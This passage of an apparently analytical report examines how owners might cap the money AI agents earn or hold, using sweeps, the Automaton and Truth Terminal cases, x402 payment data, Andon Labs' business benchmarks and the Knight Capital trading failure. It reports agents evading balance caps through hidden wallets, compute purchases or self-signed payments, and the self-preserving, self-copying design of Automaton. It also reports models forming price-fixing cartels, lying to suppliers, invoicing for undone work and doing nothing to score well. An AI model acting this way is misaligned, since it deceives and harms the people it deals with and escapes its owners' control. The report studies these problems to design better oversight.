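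The drawback is that the business can run only as long as the owner keeps sending money. Even an ordinary sweep can leave the agent unable to do a job it has been paid for. If a customer pays $500 in advance for a job that needs $300 of materials, Auto-Collect may leave the agent with $60. The owner has to either set a reserve large enough for the biggest job or be available to send the money back.

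### What a sweep needs

Someone other than the agent has to know the account's balance at each check. This is easier than measuring income, because a sweep acts on the money in the account, wherever it came from.

What counts as the balance can still be unclear. Brex subtracts payments that a customer has started but the bank has not yet processed, so that a sweep doesn't take money needed for a bill. Under this method, an agent with $5,000 in an account with a $100 maximum could start a $4,900 payment before the rule runs, leaving no excess to move. If it could then cancel the payment, it would keep the full $5,000 until the next scheduled run.

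The provider or owner must also be able to move the money without the agent's consent. At Mercury, only an account's administrators can create, edit or remove a rule, so the agent must not be one of them. On a blockchain, somebody besides the agent needs a key or a standing permission to take money from the wallet. If the agent has the only key, every sweep needs its signature, so it can keep its savings by refusing to sign.

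Finally, the money has to go somewhere the agent can't draw on it. An automatic rule at Mercury can send a surplus to an account at another bank but can't pull money back from it. The owner still has to make sure the agent has no other way to draw on the outside account. The money takes one to three business days to arrive.

An Ampersend owner's main account doesn't fully meet this condition if auto top-up is on. The agent doesn't control the main account, but whenever it runs its wallet down, the main account refills the wallet. An agent that lost $50 every day could draw $1,500 from the main account in 30 days, unless its monthly limit stopped it sooner. Top-ups refill the wallet to the daily limit, so anyone who got that limit raised from $50 to $5,000 would also raise the amount the main account sends. Sending the collected money to a separate address would prevent top-ups from drawing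 on it.

### Wealth outside the account

Like a spending limit, a sweep covers only one account. An agent with five wallets and a $100 trigger on each can therefore hold nearly $500 without setting off a transfer. An agent that finds its own customers also has some influence over where they pay. CoinLab notes that Taskmarket's buyers can pay in OUSD or USDC, on either of two blockchains. If the marketplace allowed it, an agent could ask for payment to a second wallet that its owner didn't know about.

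An agent can also convert its money into another asset before the sweep. The agent in the example spends $20 of its $50 daily limit on running costs. If it spends the other $30 on prepaid computing credit, its balance returns to $60 every evening. If Auto-Collect checks the balance then, it never finds enough to trigger a transfer. After a year, the owner would have received nothing through Auto-Collect, and the agent would have $10,950 of computing credit. A lower spending limit would slow this down, since with a limit of $30 a day the agent could buy only $10 of credit a day.

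An honest shop can end up in the same position unintentionally. If it spends its takings on stock, its account balance stays low while the stock builds up. The sweep will collect the money when the shop sells the stock for cash, but until then the owner needs an inventory to know how much the agent has.

A sweep may even encourage such purchases, much as some departments rush to spend their budgets before the year ends. If an agent is told to increase the money in its wallet, every transfer to the owner looks like a loss, and buying something first looks better. An owner can weaken this incentive by counting the transferred money as part of the agent's profit.

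## Automaton and Truth Terminal: agents with wallets of their own

In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil released an open-source agent meant to run without an owner's money. According to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program generates its own Ethereum wallet when it first starts, sets up its own access to paid computing, and then works from an opening instruction that its human creator wrote. It must pay for its servers and language model use, and "if it cannot pay, it stops existing." The creator can still add funds with a one-line command, so an automaton may run on donated money for as long as somebody is willing to provide it.

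An automaton's credit balance determines which of four "survival tiers" it is in. In the normal tier, it uses the most capable models and wakes often to check for work. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. In the critical tier, it uses a model as little as possible while "seeking any path to revenue", and at zero it stops. An automaton with more credit therefore runs on a better model, which presumably helps it earn more. There is no tier above normal, but every extra dollar postpones the next downgrade. A successful automaton can also use its savings to rent another server, start a copy of itself there and put money in the copy's wallet, which a cap on the first wallet would not cover.

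The program's financial rules cap transfers, payments for services and spending on models, and require a minimum reserve. The caps all apply to gross outlays. Conway Research describes no limit on what an automaton may earn or hold.

Those rules are also weaker than Circle's, because they run on the agent's own machine. An automaton has command-line access to that machine and can edit its own source code, except for a few protected files that contain its "constitution" and core laws. The software logs every edit, and the creator has the right to inspect them. But if the agent can read its wallet's key, it can bypass the rules by signing a payment directly, and the blockchain will accept it.

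The constitution forbids spam, scams and deception, and requires the automaton to accept its own end rather than harm a human. An agent in the critical tier must look hard for money while avoiding several of the easiest ways to get it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw models take more forbidden shortcuts in a similar situation, when the approved route was blocked.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a research design in which a blockchain program enforces a minimum balance that the agent can't change. The program deducts a charge from the agent's account in every cycle of operation, and rejects the cycle if the balance has fallen below the minimum. The agent doesn't authorise the charge and can't skip it. The agent can't yet earn money. Since the program controls the account, it could in principle remove any balance above a ceiling in the same step, but the design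 contains no such rule.

Automaton drew criticism from its first week. Christopher (2026) reported in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin objected to agents that lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Christopher wanted more such experiments in controlled settings, but found it somewhat concerning to make survival the design goal when models already go to some lengths to avoid being switched off.

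### Breaking even

Whether an automaton can do without gifts depends on the break-even condition from Qu and colleagues, which they write as

> E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue, and the last cost, C_retry, is for repeating failed work. C_retry can be large, since an agent that fails at half its jobs pays for two attempts for each one it can bill.

An agent can meet this condition and still go broke, because revenue is uneven. Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run and finds a $50 job on 48% of days. It breaks even on average, but a balance with no upward trend eventually falls to zero, however large it was at the start. If the agent finds a job on 55% of days, it averages a surplus of $3.50 a day. It then has a little under a 30% chance of ever running out of money if it starts with $100, and about a 0.3% chance if it starts with $500.

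So savings protect a self-funding agent the way a patient owner protects other agents, and a balance cap removes that protection. If a sweep kept this agent at or below $100, five days in a row without a job would stop it, and on average that would happen in less than 100 days. This may suit a principal who wants the agent to keep needing help, but it won't suit one who wants a dependable business.

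Once an agent earns enough to cover its costs, its owner can no longer stop it by withholding money, so its host becomes the main point of control. Automaton has the tools to copy itself to other hosts, but Conway Cloud, the company's own service, could still switch off an automaton that rents everything from it.

### What such agents have earned

Few reliable records exist, and none of those below covers an automaton. When Automaton came out, Christopher noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

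Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At a running cost of a dollar an hour, that would pay for the week and leave $32. Recent trials with the strongest models have cost much more to run. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent $350, a computer and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours it had $250.50, five more users and no new revenue. It made several legitimate changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

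The same group then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. According to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), they made nothing. They used about $2,800 worth of model time and spent $360 on other things, a total of roughly $150 per agent per day. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The experimenters voided the invoices, but if a stranger had paid one, the deposit would have looked just like income from a sale.

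In September 2026 an agent that said it was about 12 days old was emailing people to ask for freelance work that would pay for its tokens. At least one agent looking for work has found a customer, who paid it $8 (Bronsdon, 2026, *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*). That would cover eight hours for an agent that costs a dollar an hour to run.

### Truth Terminal's gifts and tokens

The best-known fortune linked to an agent came from gifts rather than work or trading. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and developer from New Zealand, put on the social network X in 2024. That July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an unknown person created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on the chatbot's favourite themes. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT in its posts, and people sent the token to its wallet, which Ayrey controlled.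 The wallet's tokens were soon worth more than a million dollars. The market value of all GOAT passed $1 billion in November, and the price fell by more than 90% over the following year.

An outlay cap of zero would have prevented none of this growth, because Truth Terminal didn't have to spend anything. Andreessen's gift was an inflow, about forty times what a cap of $1,200 a month would have allowed. The tokens are harder to cap, because their price can rise after they arrive. Suppose people send an agent a million tokens when each is worth a tenth of a cent. That counts as $1,000 toward an inflow cap. If the price then rises to a dollar, the agent has a million dollars' worth of tokens, but still only $1,000 has counted toward the cap.

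A net-position cap would cover the gain, but the market price overstates the value of a large holding in a little-traded token, because selling it pushes the price down. Truth Terminal's own posts also helped make GOAT popular, so an agent in its position can increase its wealth by publishing, which no cap on payments restricts.

### Seeing a payment and stopping it

Anyone who knows a blockchain wallet's address can see every payment into it, so an owner or regulator can add up its receipts without asking a bank. Automatons make this easier by registering in a public directory of agents.

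A recipient's wallet cannot refuse a stablecoin transfer, because the transfer changes two entries in a ledger kept by the token's own contract and does not involve the wallet. Wallet providers therefore generally place their controls on outgoing transfers. Ripple makes each of its business wallets deposit-only until the customer writes a policy for sending. Realms' *Treasury* describes shared accounts for online organisations, where anybody can deposit tokens but members must approve withdrawals.

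The one exception is that the issuer of a stablecoin may be able to block an address, as Circle can with USDC. This could stop an agent's income in that token, but it would also stop the agent from sending the token, and Circle can't block ether or GOAT.

An inflow cap on an ordinary blockchain wallet therefore has to work after the money arrives. Each possible response has a drawback:

- The agent can send the excess back. If it also has a $1,000 spending limit, though, it can't return a $5,000 payment in one go, and the sending address may belong to an exchange that pools many customers' money.
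- Somebody can lock the excess, which requires a key or a contract that the agent can't override.
- The owner can freeze the wallet until the next period. Then anyone who wants to put the agent out of business can do so by sending it money.

For sales through x402, the protocol for paying websites per request, a cap could take effect sooner. The buyer signs an authorisation, and a company called a facilitator checks it and submits it to the blockchain. A facilitator that kept a running total of the agent's sales could decline to submit a payment that would take the total over the cap, and the seller's website could stop offering the service. But the agent could switch to another facilitator or ask customers to pay its wallet directly. It could also open a second wallet. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can create accounts and move funds on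 these systems without registration or identification.

### What the payment record leaves out

Two studies of x402 found similar totals, but they show how hard it is to tell from the public payment records what the payments were for. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the Base study that EconoTimes reported on, also has a rougher count for Solana, and its two counts add up to about 186 million payments and $53.2 million. The periods and blockchains covered by the two studies differ somewhat.

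Ling and colleagues looked at where the money ended up. If one source had funded many wallets that all paid the same recipient, they treated them all as one linked group. They classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if no money ever left the group. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves a total of 27 million times, then stopped within two seconds of each other. In another group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which took in $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the funder.

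An inflow cap on that recipient would have counted the full $415,765, although the group was hardly any richer. A net-position cap on the whole group would have made more sense, but applying it would have required knowing which wallets belonged to the group. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because a company that hosts wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, and on the blockchain this looks much like one operator paying itself.

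Inflating the payment count is cheap because facilitators usually pay the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues put the fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base at about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. Their lower bound on independent trade is $187,861, the amount they traced to listed services. Their upper bound is $20.3 million, more than a hundred times as much.

Hodge instead tested whether the payers were AI agents. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. A loose test counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required months of activity and either a public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. Depending on the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The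 tests may miss agents that buy the same service at the same price every time, because their payment records look the same as an ordinary script's.

Other organisations interpret the same kind of data differently. The analytics company Dune labels these payments as commerce between businesses, with high confidence. Visa gives an "adjusted" total of about $15.0 million since May 2025. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11.64 million payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, and interprets them as a market for small, repeated services. It reports 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, so the average seller received less than $8 in the month.

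Most listed sellers have done no better. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 services on Base in the main x402 catalogue, but these listed only 811 different payment recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment, with median lifetime revenue of $3.96, and 97 had received at least $100. Some of the sellers may be agents and others are surely people or companies, but the blockchain doesn't distinguish them. An owner who wanted to cap an agent's sales would need its orders and proof of delivery as well as its receipts, and the agent itself usually keeps those records.

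## Andon Labs' AI-run businesses, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests the safety of AI models, gives agents businesses to run and publishes how much they make or lose. In its simulated business, the best model turns $500 into more than $15,000 in a year. In its latest test with real money, all fifteen businesses made a loss.

### A year with a simulated vending machine

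In Andon Labs' current simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Card payments reach its account within a day, but the model has to collect cash from the machine. The run ends early if the model can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

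Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try to change a deal after making it. Deliveries arrive late, good suppliers go out of business and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 per simulated day.

Andon Labs tells the model in the instructions that the score is the money in the account at the end of the year and that unrealised profits don't count.

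| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |

Each figure is an average of five or six runs. Opus 5 led in July 2026, but two OpenAI models had overtaken it by late September, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, came twelfth, as 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported. It recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected all year that it was being tested. When a supplier closed, the model assumed the closure was staged, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

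Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that estimate.

A year's run costs $810 in model fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. The simulated profits are about 18 times the fees for Astra and more than 130 times for Sol, so both would easily meet the largest part of the break-even condition from Qu and colleagues. But a real business would probably need far more of the model's time. Astra's fees are about $2.20 per simulated day, whereas the agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial each used roughly $130 of model time a day.

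The simulation also provides the customers. In the first version, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model picked a reference price, normal daily sales and an elasticity for each product. Elasticity measures how strongly sales respond to price. If a drink has a reference price of $2, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5, charging $2.20, or 10% more, reduces sales by 15% to 8.5 a day. The program then adjusted sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, added some randomness, and limited sales to what was in stock.

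An agent that keeps the machine full at sensible prices will have buyers. A high score is good evidence that a model can find suppliers, bargain and keep a small business going for a year, but much weaker evidence that it can attract customers who don't already walk past.

### Net worth and the bank balance

The first version of Vending-Bench, from February 2025, used a different score:

> net worth = cash in hand + cash not yet collected from the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale purchase price

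An agent with $300 in its account, $150 in the machine and stock that cost $700 has a net worth of $1,150. If Vending-Bench 2 ended that day, it would score $300. A $500 balance cap would also apply only to the $300, although the agent's net worth is more than twice what it started with.

Backlund and Petersson's results show this gap between net worth and account balance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth at $2,218, followed by o3-mini at $907. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Net worth rose in seven of the ten runs by the two leading models, but only one run ended with more than $500 in the account. A $500 limit on the final balance would have missed six of the seven agents that had become richer.

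One run had more than $500 in cash, but another had the highest net worth. In that second run, Sonnet kept accumulating stock because it ordered new products when the machine ran low, even if it already had some in storage. Backlund and Petersson consider this partly mismanagement. An owner who looked only at the account would have thought the business with the highest net worth was struggling.

Valuing stock at its purchase price also has problems. If a supplier tricks an agent into paying $3 for a drink that it can sell for only $2, the agent's net worth doesn't change at first, because its cash falls by $3 and its stock rises by $3. The loss appears only when the agent sells the drink. Goods that an agent gets for free are undervalued, since their purchase price is zero. GPT-6 Sol sometimes kept and sold goods that suppliers had never charged it for. A net-position cap that used this formula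 would not count those goods until customers paid for them.

In a vending machine business, these errors disappear within weeks as the stock sells. They would last longer if an agent bought equipment or goods nobody wanted.

### How models increased their balances

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents operate vending machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score.

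In a July 2026 round, three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to management and asked that Opus be fined or disqualified. The models could email management, but it never intervened. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for the third model, Kimi K3.

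Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 went further and planned to become a competitor's wholesaler so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Its rivals in five Arena games, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never started price collusion, but Fable 5 did. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It sent other agents about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, and it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

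Some of these models recognised that they were breaking rules. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting it as market stabilisation. It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. It is hard to predict how the model would treat real customers, because it may behave better when people could be hurt, but it may also mistake a real shop for a simulation.

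Misconduct didn't reliably increase earnings. Fable 5 finished behind both rivals in the Arena and earned less on its own than Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score so far, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. But Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and made less money.

Some of the lies did save money. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda when it told another that it paid $1.00, a price the first supplier had refused to give it. The second supplier matched the false price. Buying 1,000 sodas at that price would save the agent $350 and let it buy more under its spending cap. A payment provider would see that the agent was spending less, but not that it had lied to get the lower price.

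A cap on payments might even make price collusion more tempting, because an agent that can't sell more can increase its profit only by widening its margin. Suppose an agent buys drinks at $1.50 each and may receive at most $1,200 a month. At a competitive price of $1.80, it reaches the cap after 667 bottles and makes a profit of $200. At $2.15, it reaches the cap after only 558 bottles and makes about $363. If its spending is capped at $1,000 a month instead, it can buy 667 bottles, on which it makes $200 at the lower price and $433 at the higher one. Nobody seems to have tested whether models respond to a cap this way, and Vending-Bench would be a convenient place to try.

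### Developers' rules about acquiring resources

The developers of these models have written rules on acquiring resources. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to pursue goals of their own, including by accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways.

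Neither rule sets an amount. If a principal asks an agent to buy a $400 part, raising $10,000 would go beyond the task. But Andon Labs asks its agents to make as much money as possible, so GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 was within the task, and $15 million would have been too. Under rules like these, the size of the balance depends on the principal's instructions, so a principal who wants a limit has to state one.

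The rules apply more to how a model earns its money. A plan to control a rival's supplies is a plan to gain power over somebody. No cap on payments or holdings would prevent it, because influence over a rival's prices doesn't appear in any account, and selling drinks wholesale is normal. A bank would have seen a few payments from another vending business. Andon Labs could tell what Fable 5 intended only because it read the model's reasoning.

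These rules depend on the model's behaviour, which can change with each release. Andon Labs found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, no deception in Opus 4.8, and a partial return to the older pattern in Fable 5. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. An owner who upgrades an agent's model may therefore unknowingly change how the agent handles resources, but a spending limit at the bank stays the same.

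### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes part of the instructions, which told the model to make a profit and warned, "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". In effect, this capped net spending (spending minus income) at the starting balance.

The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The biggest drop came after Claude bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them below cost. For a time, Claude also told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. This mistake was harmless, but an agent with a real second account could have used the same message to divert income from its owner, and the bank that ran the shop's actual account would have had no way to notice.

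In a second phase, the companies switched to newer Claude models, gave the agent better tools for tracking costs and added another agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. The chief executive was meant to impose financial discipline, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. An owner who wants a firm limit on discounts or refunds would do better to enforce it in the payment software than to rely on a second model.

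Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. It gave one agent $100,000 to run Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and another about $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed the café's lease itself and gave the agent, Mona, full authority over operations. The café drew many customers in its first two weeks, though that doesn't mean it made a profit.

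Because of the lease, an owner may lose more than the agent's budget. If a café agent spends its whole $21,000 and the business closes, the owner still owes rent for the rest of the lease. A cap on payments counts that rent only as each month's payment falls due. A net-position cap subtracts debts from the agent's holdings, so owing more lets the agent hold more before it reaches the cap. An owner worried about debts needs a separate limit on what the agent may sign.

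A café's stock is also hard to value because its sale value changes within a day. A tray of pastries that cost $100 in the morning may be worth nothing by closing time. If the owner's books still value unsold food at cost, a café that wastes a lot of it will appear to be approaching a cap on holdings when it is losing money.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lets the agents choose their own businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business. The businesses launched on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each had a US bank account, a debit card, a Stripe account for taking payments, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to start sub-agents. Agents could not contact strangers to sell to them.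 They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

The scoreboard on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a loss for every business, from $18 to $503. In the table below, spending is each model's revenue plus its losses, assuming the businesses had no stock of significant value at the end.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Total loss | Implied spending |
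|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,013 | $1,711 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,282 | $1,410 |
| All 15 businesses | 12 | $826 | $2,742 | $3,568 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 on advertising for each business, refused to accept websites' terms of service for the businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had found that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. Most of the agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial also spent most of their time asleep, including one that slept for more than 40 hours straight.

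Fable 5.2 made all but one of the sales, mainly of energy-code reports for builders and funeral programmes printed the same day. All its customers came through Google Ads, and about 1.7% of people who clicked bought something. Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run businesses at about 4%. If Fable had matched that rate with the same advertising and average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640, and its five businesses would have lost roughly $70 in total instead of $1,013. The loss would have been somewhat more than $70 once the cost of fulfilling the extra orders was included.

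Neither figure includes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. At the rate in Bottleneck Labs' trial, each business would have used about $420 of model time, more than two fifths of its starting money. Also, 77 hours is a short time for a new business to recover its advertising costs, especially just before the holidays. The result supports Andon Labs' view that models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. It is much weaker evidence of what the same businesses would have earned after six months.

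### Limits and visibility

Neither test capped what the agents could earn or hold. In Vending-Bench 2, the model starts with $500 and can spend until its money runs out. Faisal mentions no limit on the debit cards in Make Me a Million-Bench beyond the money in each account. As with the prepaid wallets at Fireblocks and TON, the starting balance capped an agent's total spending only until a customer's payment added to it.

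Even that limit hardly restricted spending. The funeral business had about $338 in sales and lost $503, so it spent around $841. It probably spent the most of the fifteen, and it still had almost half its money left.

A ceiling on holdings would have mattered even less. Every business started with $1,000 and ended with less, the best with $982, so a $1,000 ceiling would have had nothing to take away. In a test like this, a ceiling would have an effect only if it were set below the starting money, which would amount to giving the agent a smaller budget.

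An inflow cap is the only ceiling a loss-making business could soon have reached. If the funeral business had kept selling at the same rate, it would have hit a cap of $1,200 a month in less than twelve days while still losing money. The cap would have stopped its sales, leaving it to pay its remaining bills from savings. An owner could avoid this by applying the cap only once the business makes a profit, but somebody would have to measure that profit.

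Each outside company saw only part of these businesses. The bank could see the balance and card payments, Stripe could see customers' payments, and Google could see the advertising. Stripe normally holds a new business's first revenue for about a week or longer before sending it to the business's bank, so during a 77-hour trial the bank might have seen money going out and none coming in. Like uncollected cash in a vending machine, money held at Stripe belongs to the business but would not count toward a cap on its bank balance.

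Andon Labs could work out the businesses' net positions because it ran the platform and published their sales and losses. It had even better information in Vending-Bench, where its own program records all money and stock, so a full net-position cap would be easy to enforce. Few real owners will have such complete records, especially if the agent keeps the books.

### If the simulated profits became real

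Suppose a real vending agent did as well as GPT-6 Astra does in the simulation and sold everything at twice what it paid. To finish with $15,515, it would have to buy about $15,700 of stock over the year and sell it for about $31,500. The caps from the earlier twelve-month example would then have these effects:

- A gross outlay cap of $1,000 a month would reduce its purchases. The agent could still finish with about $11,000, which is 22 times its starting money.
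- An inflow cap of $1,200 a month would limit sales to $14,400. The agent would finish with about $7,000.
- A balance cap of $2,000 with a sweep would leave the agent with at most $2,000, and the owner would collect about $13,500.

If its profits came in steadily, the agent would reach the $2,000 ceiling after about five weeks. From then on, the sweep would probably cost the owner very little. The earlier example assumed that an agent could reinvest every dollar at the same return, so removing money slowed its growth. But the vending machine in the first Vending-Bench had only twelve slots, and after filling them an agent would have little use for another $10,000. The owner could take nearly all the profit without reducing sales, as long as the agent kept enough for its next orders.

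If money were collected from the agent in Vending-Bench 2, the score would have to include it. Otherwise the agent would have a reason to stock up before each transfer, as an agent under Ampersend's sweep does, and then to sell the stock for cash before the final count at the end of the year.

It is uncertain whether real agents will soon earn that much. The best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $822 a month, according to Andon Labs' trend line. At that pace, models would need nearly five more years to reach the estimated $63,000. But an agent only has to cover its costs to outgrow its owner's control, and on the conversion figures above, Fable 5.2's businesses were within about $70 of that before paying for the model itself. Agents in the simulation already accumulate thirty times their starting money, so an owner could test a ceiling there before a real business needs one.

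## Automated trading: Knight Capital and language models that trade

A trading agent can put its whole balance through a market many times a day, whereas a shop needs a customer for every sale. Each purchase counts as spending and each sale as income. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 on a market that charges 2.3% per swap, and it puts its whole balance into an asset and sells it back 15 times while prices stay the same. It pays out about $11,000, receives about $10,500 and ends with just under $500. The two totals measure how much the agent traded and are a very poor guide to how much money it has.

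If the agent instead buys once and waits, its wealth can rise or fall a lot without any further payments. Borrowing magnifies the effect, because the agent gains or loses on the borrowed money as well as its own.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made unintended trades for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

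The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician didn't copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

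On 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached the program sending the orders. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

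A limit on the size of each order would have done little, since the average trade was only about 100 shares. A limit on the total position might have worked. Many of the unwanted shares went into an internal account, the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its gross position (everything it held or owed added together), but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. The firm's unwanted positions reached more than 3,000 times that limit. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

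Senior staff could see a large position building when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed only completed trades, sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

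### Net and gross exposure

A trader with a long position owns shares and gains when their price rises. A trader with a short position has sold borrowed shares and gains by buying them back after the price falls. Knight ended up with a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Knight's net exposure, the difference between its long and short positions, was $350 million. Its gross exposure, the sum of the two, was $6.65 billion, 19 times as much. Knight's loss was larger than its net exposure but only 7% of its gross exposure.

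A cap on positions therefore has to specify which positions may offset each other. Netting is safe when a trader is long and short the same number of shares in the same company, because a price change brings equal gains and losses. Knight was long in some companies and short in others, and their prices could move independently. A rule that allowed netting only within a single stock would have counted the full $6.65 billion. An owner might let an agent net two dollar stablecoins against each other, but would then be relying on both to keep their value.

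Knight's trades would not have breached a net-position cap of the kind described so far, because buying shares on credit or selling borrowed ones initially adds as much to a firm's debts as to its assets. Knight's losses then reduced its net worth, taking it further below any such cap. An owner who wants to limit how much an agent can lose through borrowing needs a separate cap on gross exposure.

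Caps on payments would have given equally odd results. A cap on inflows would have counted the $3.15 billion from short sales as income, although Knight had to return the shares. A cap on net outlay would have subtracted that sum from Knight's purchases and counted only about $350 million. In any case, US share trades in 2012 settled three business days later, so a bank that watched only Knight's payments would have seen none of these trades during the 45 minutes.

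Knight's own trading also affected the market prices at which its positions would be valued. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. As with Truth Terminal's tokens, the market price was a poor guide to how much such a large holding would sell for.

### Checks before an order leaves the broker

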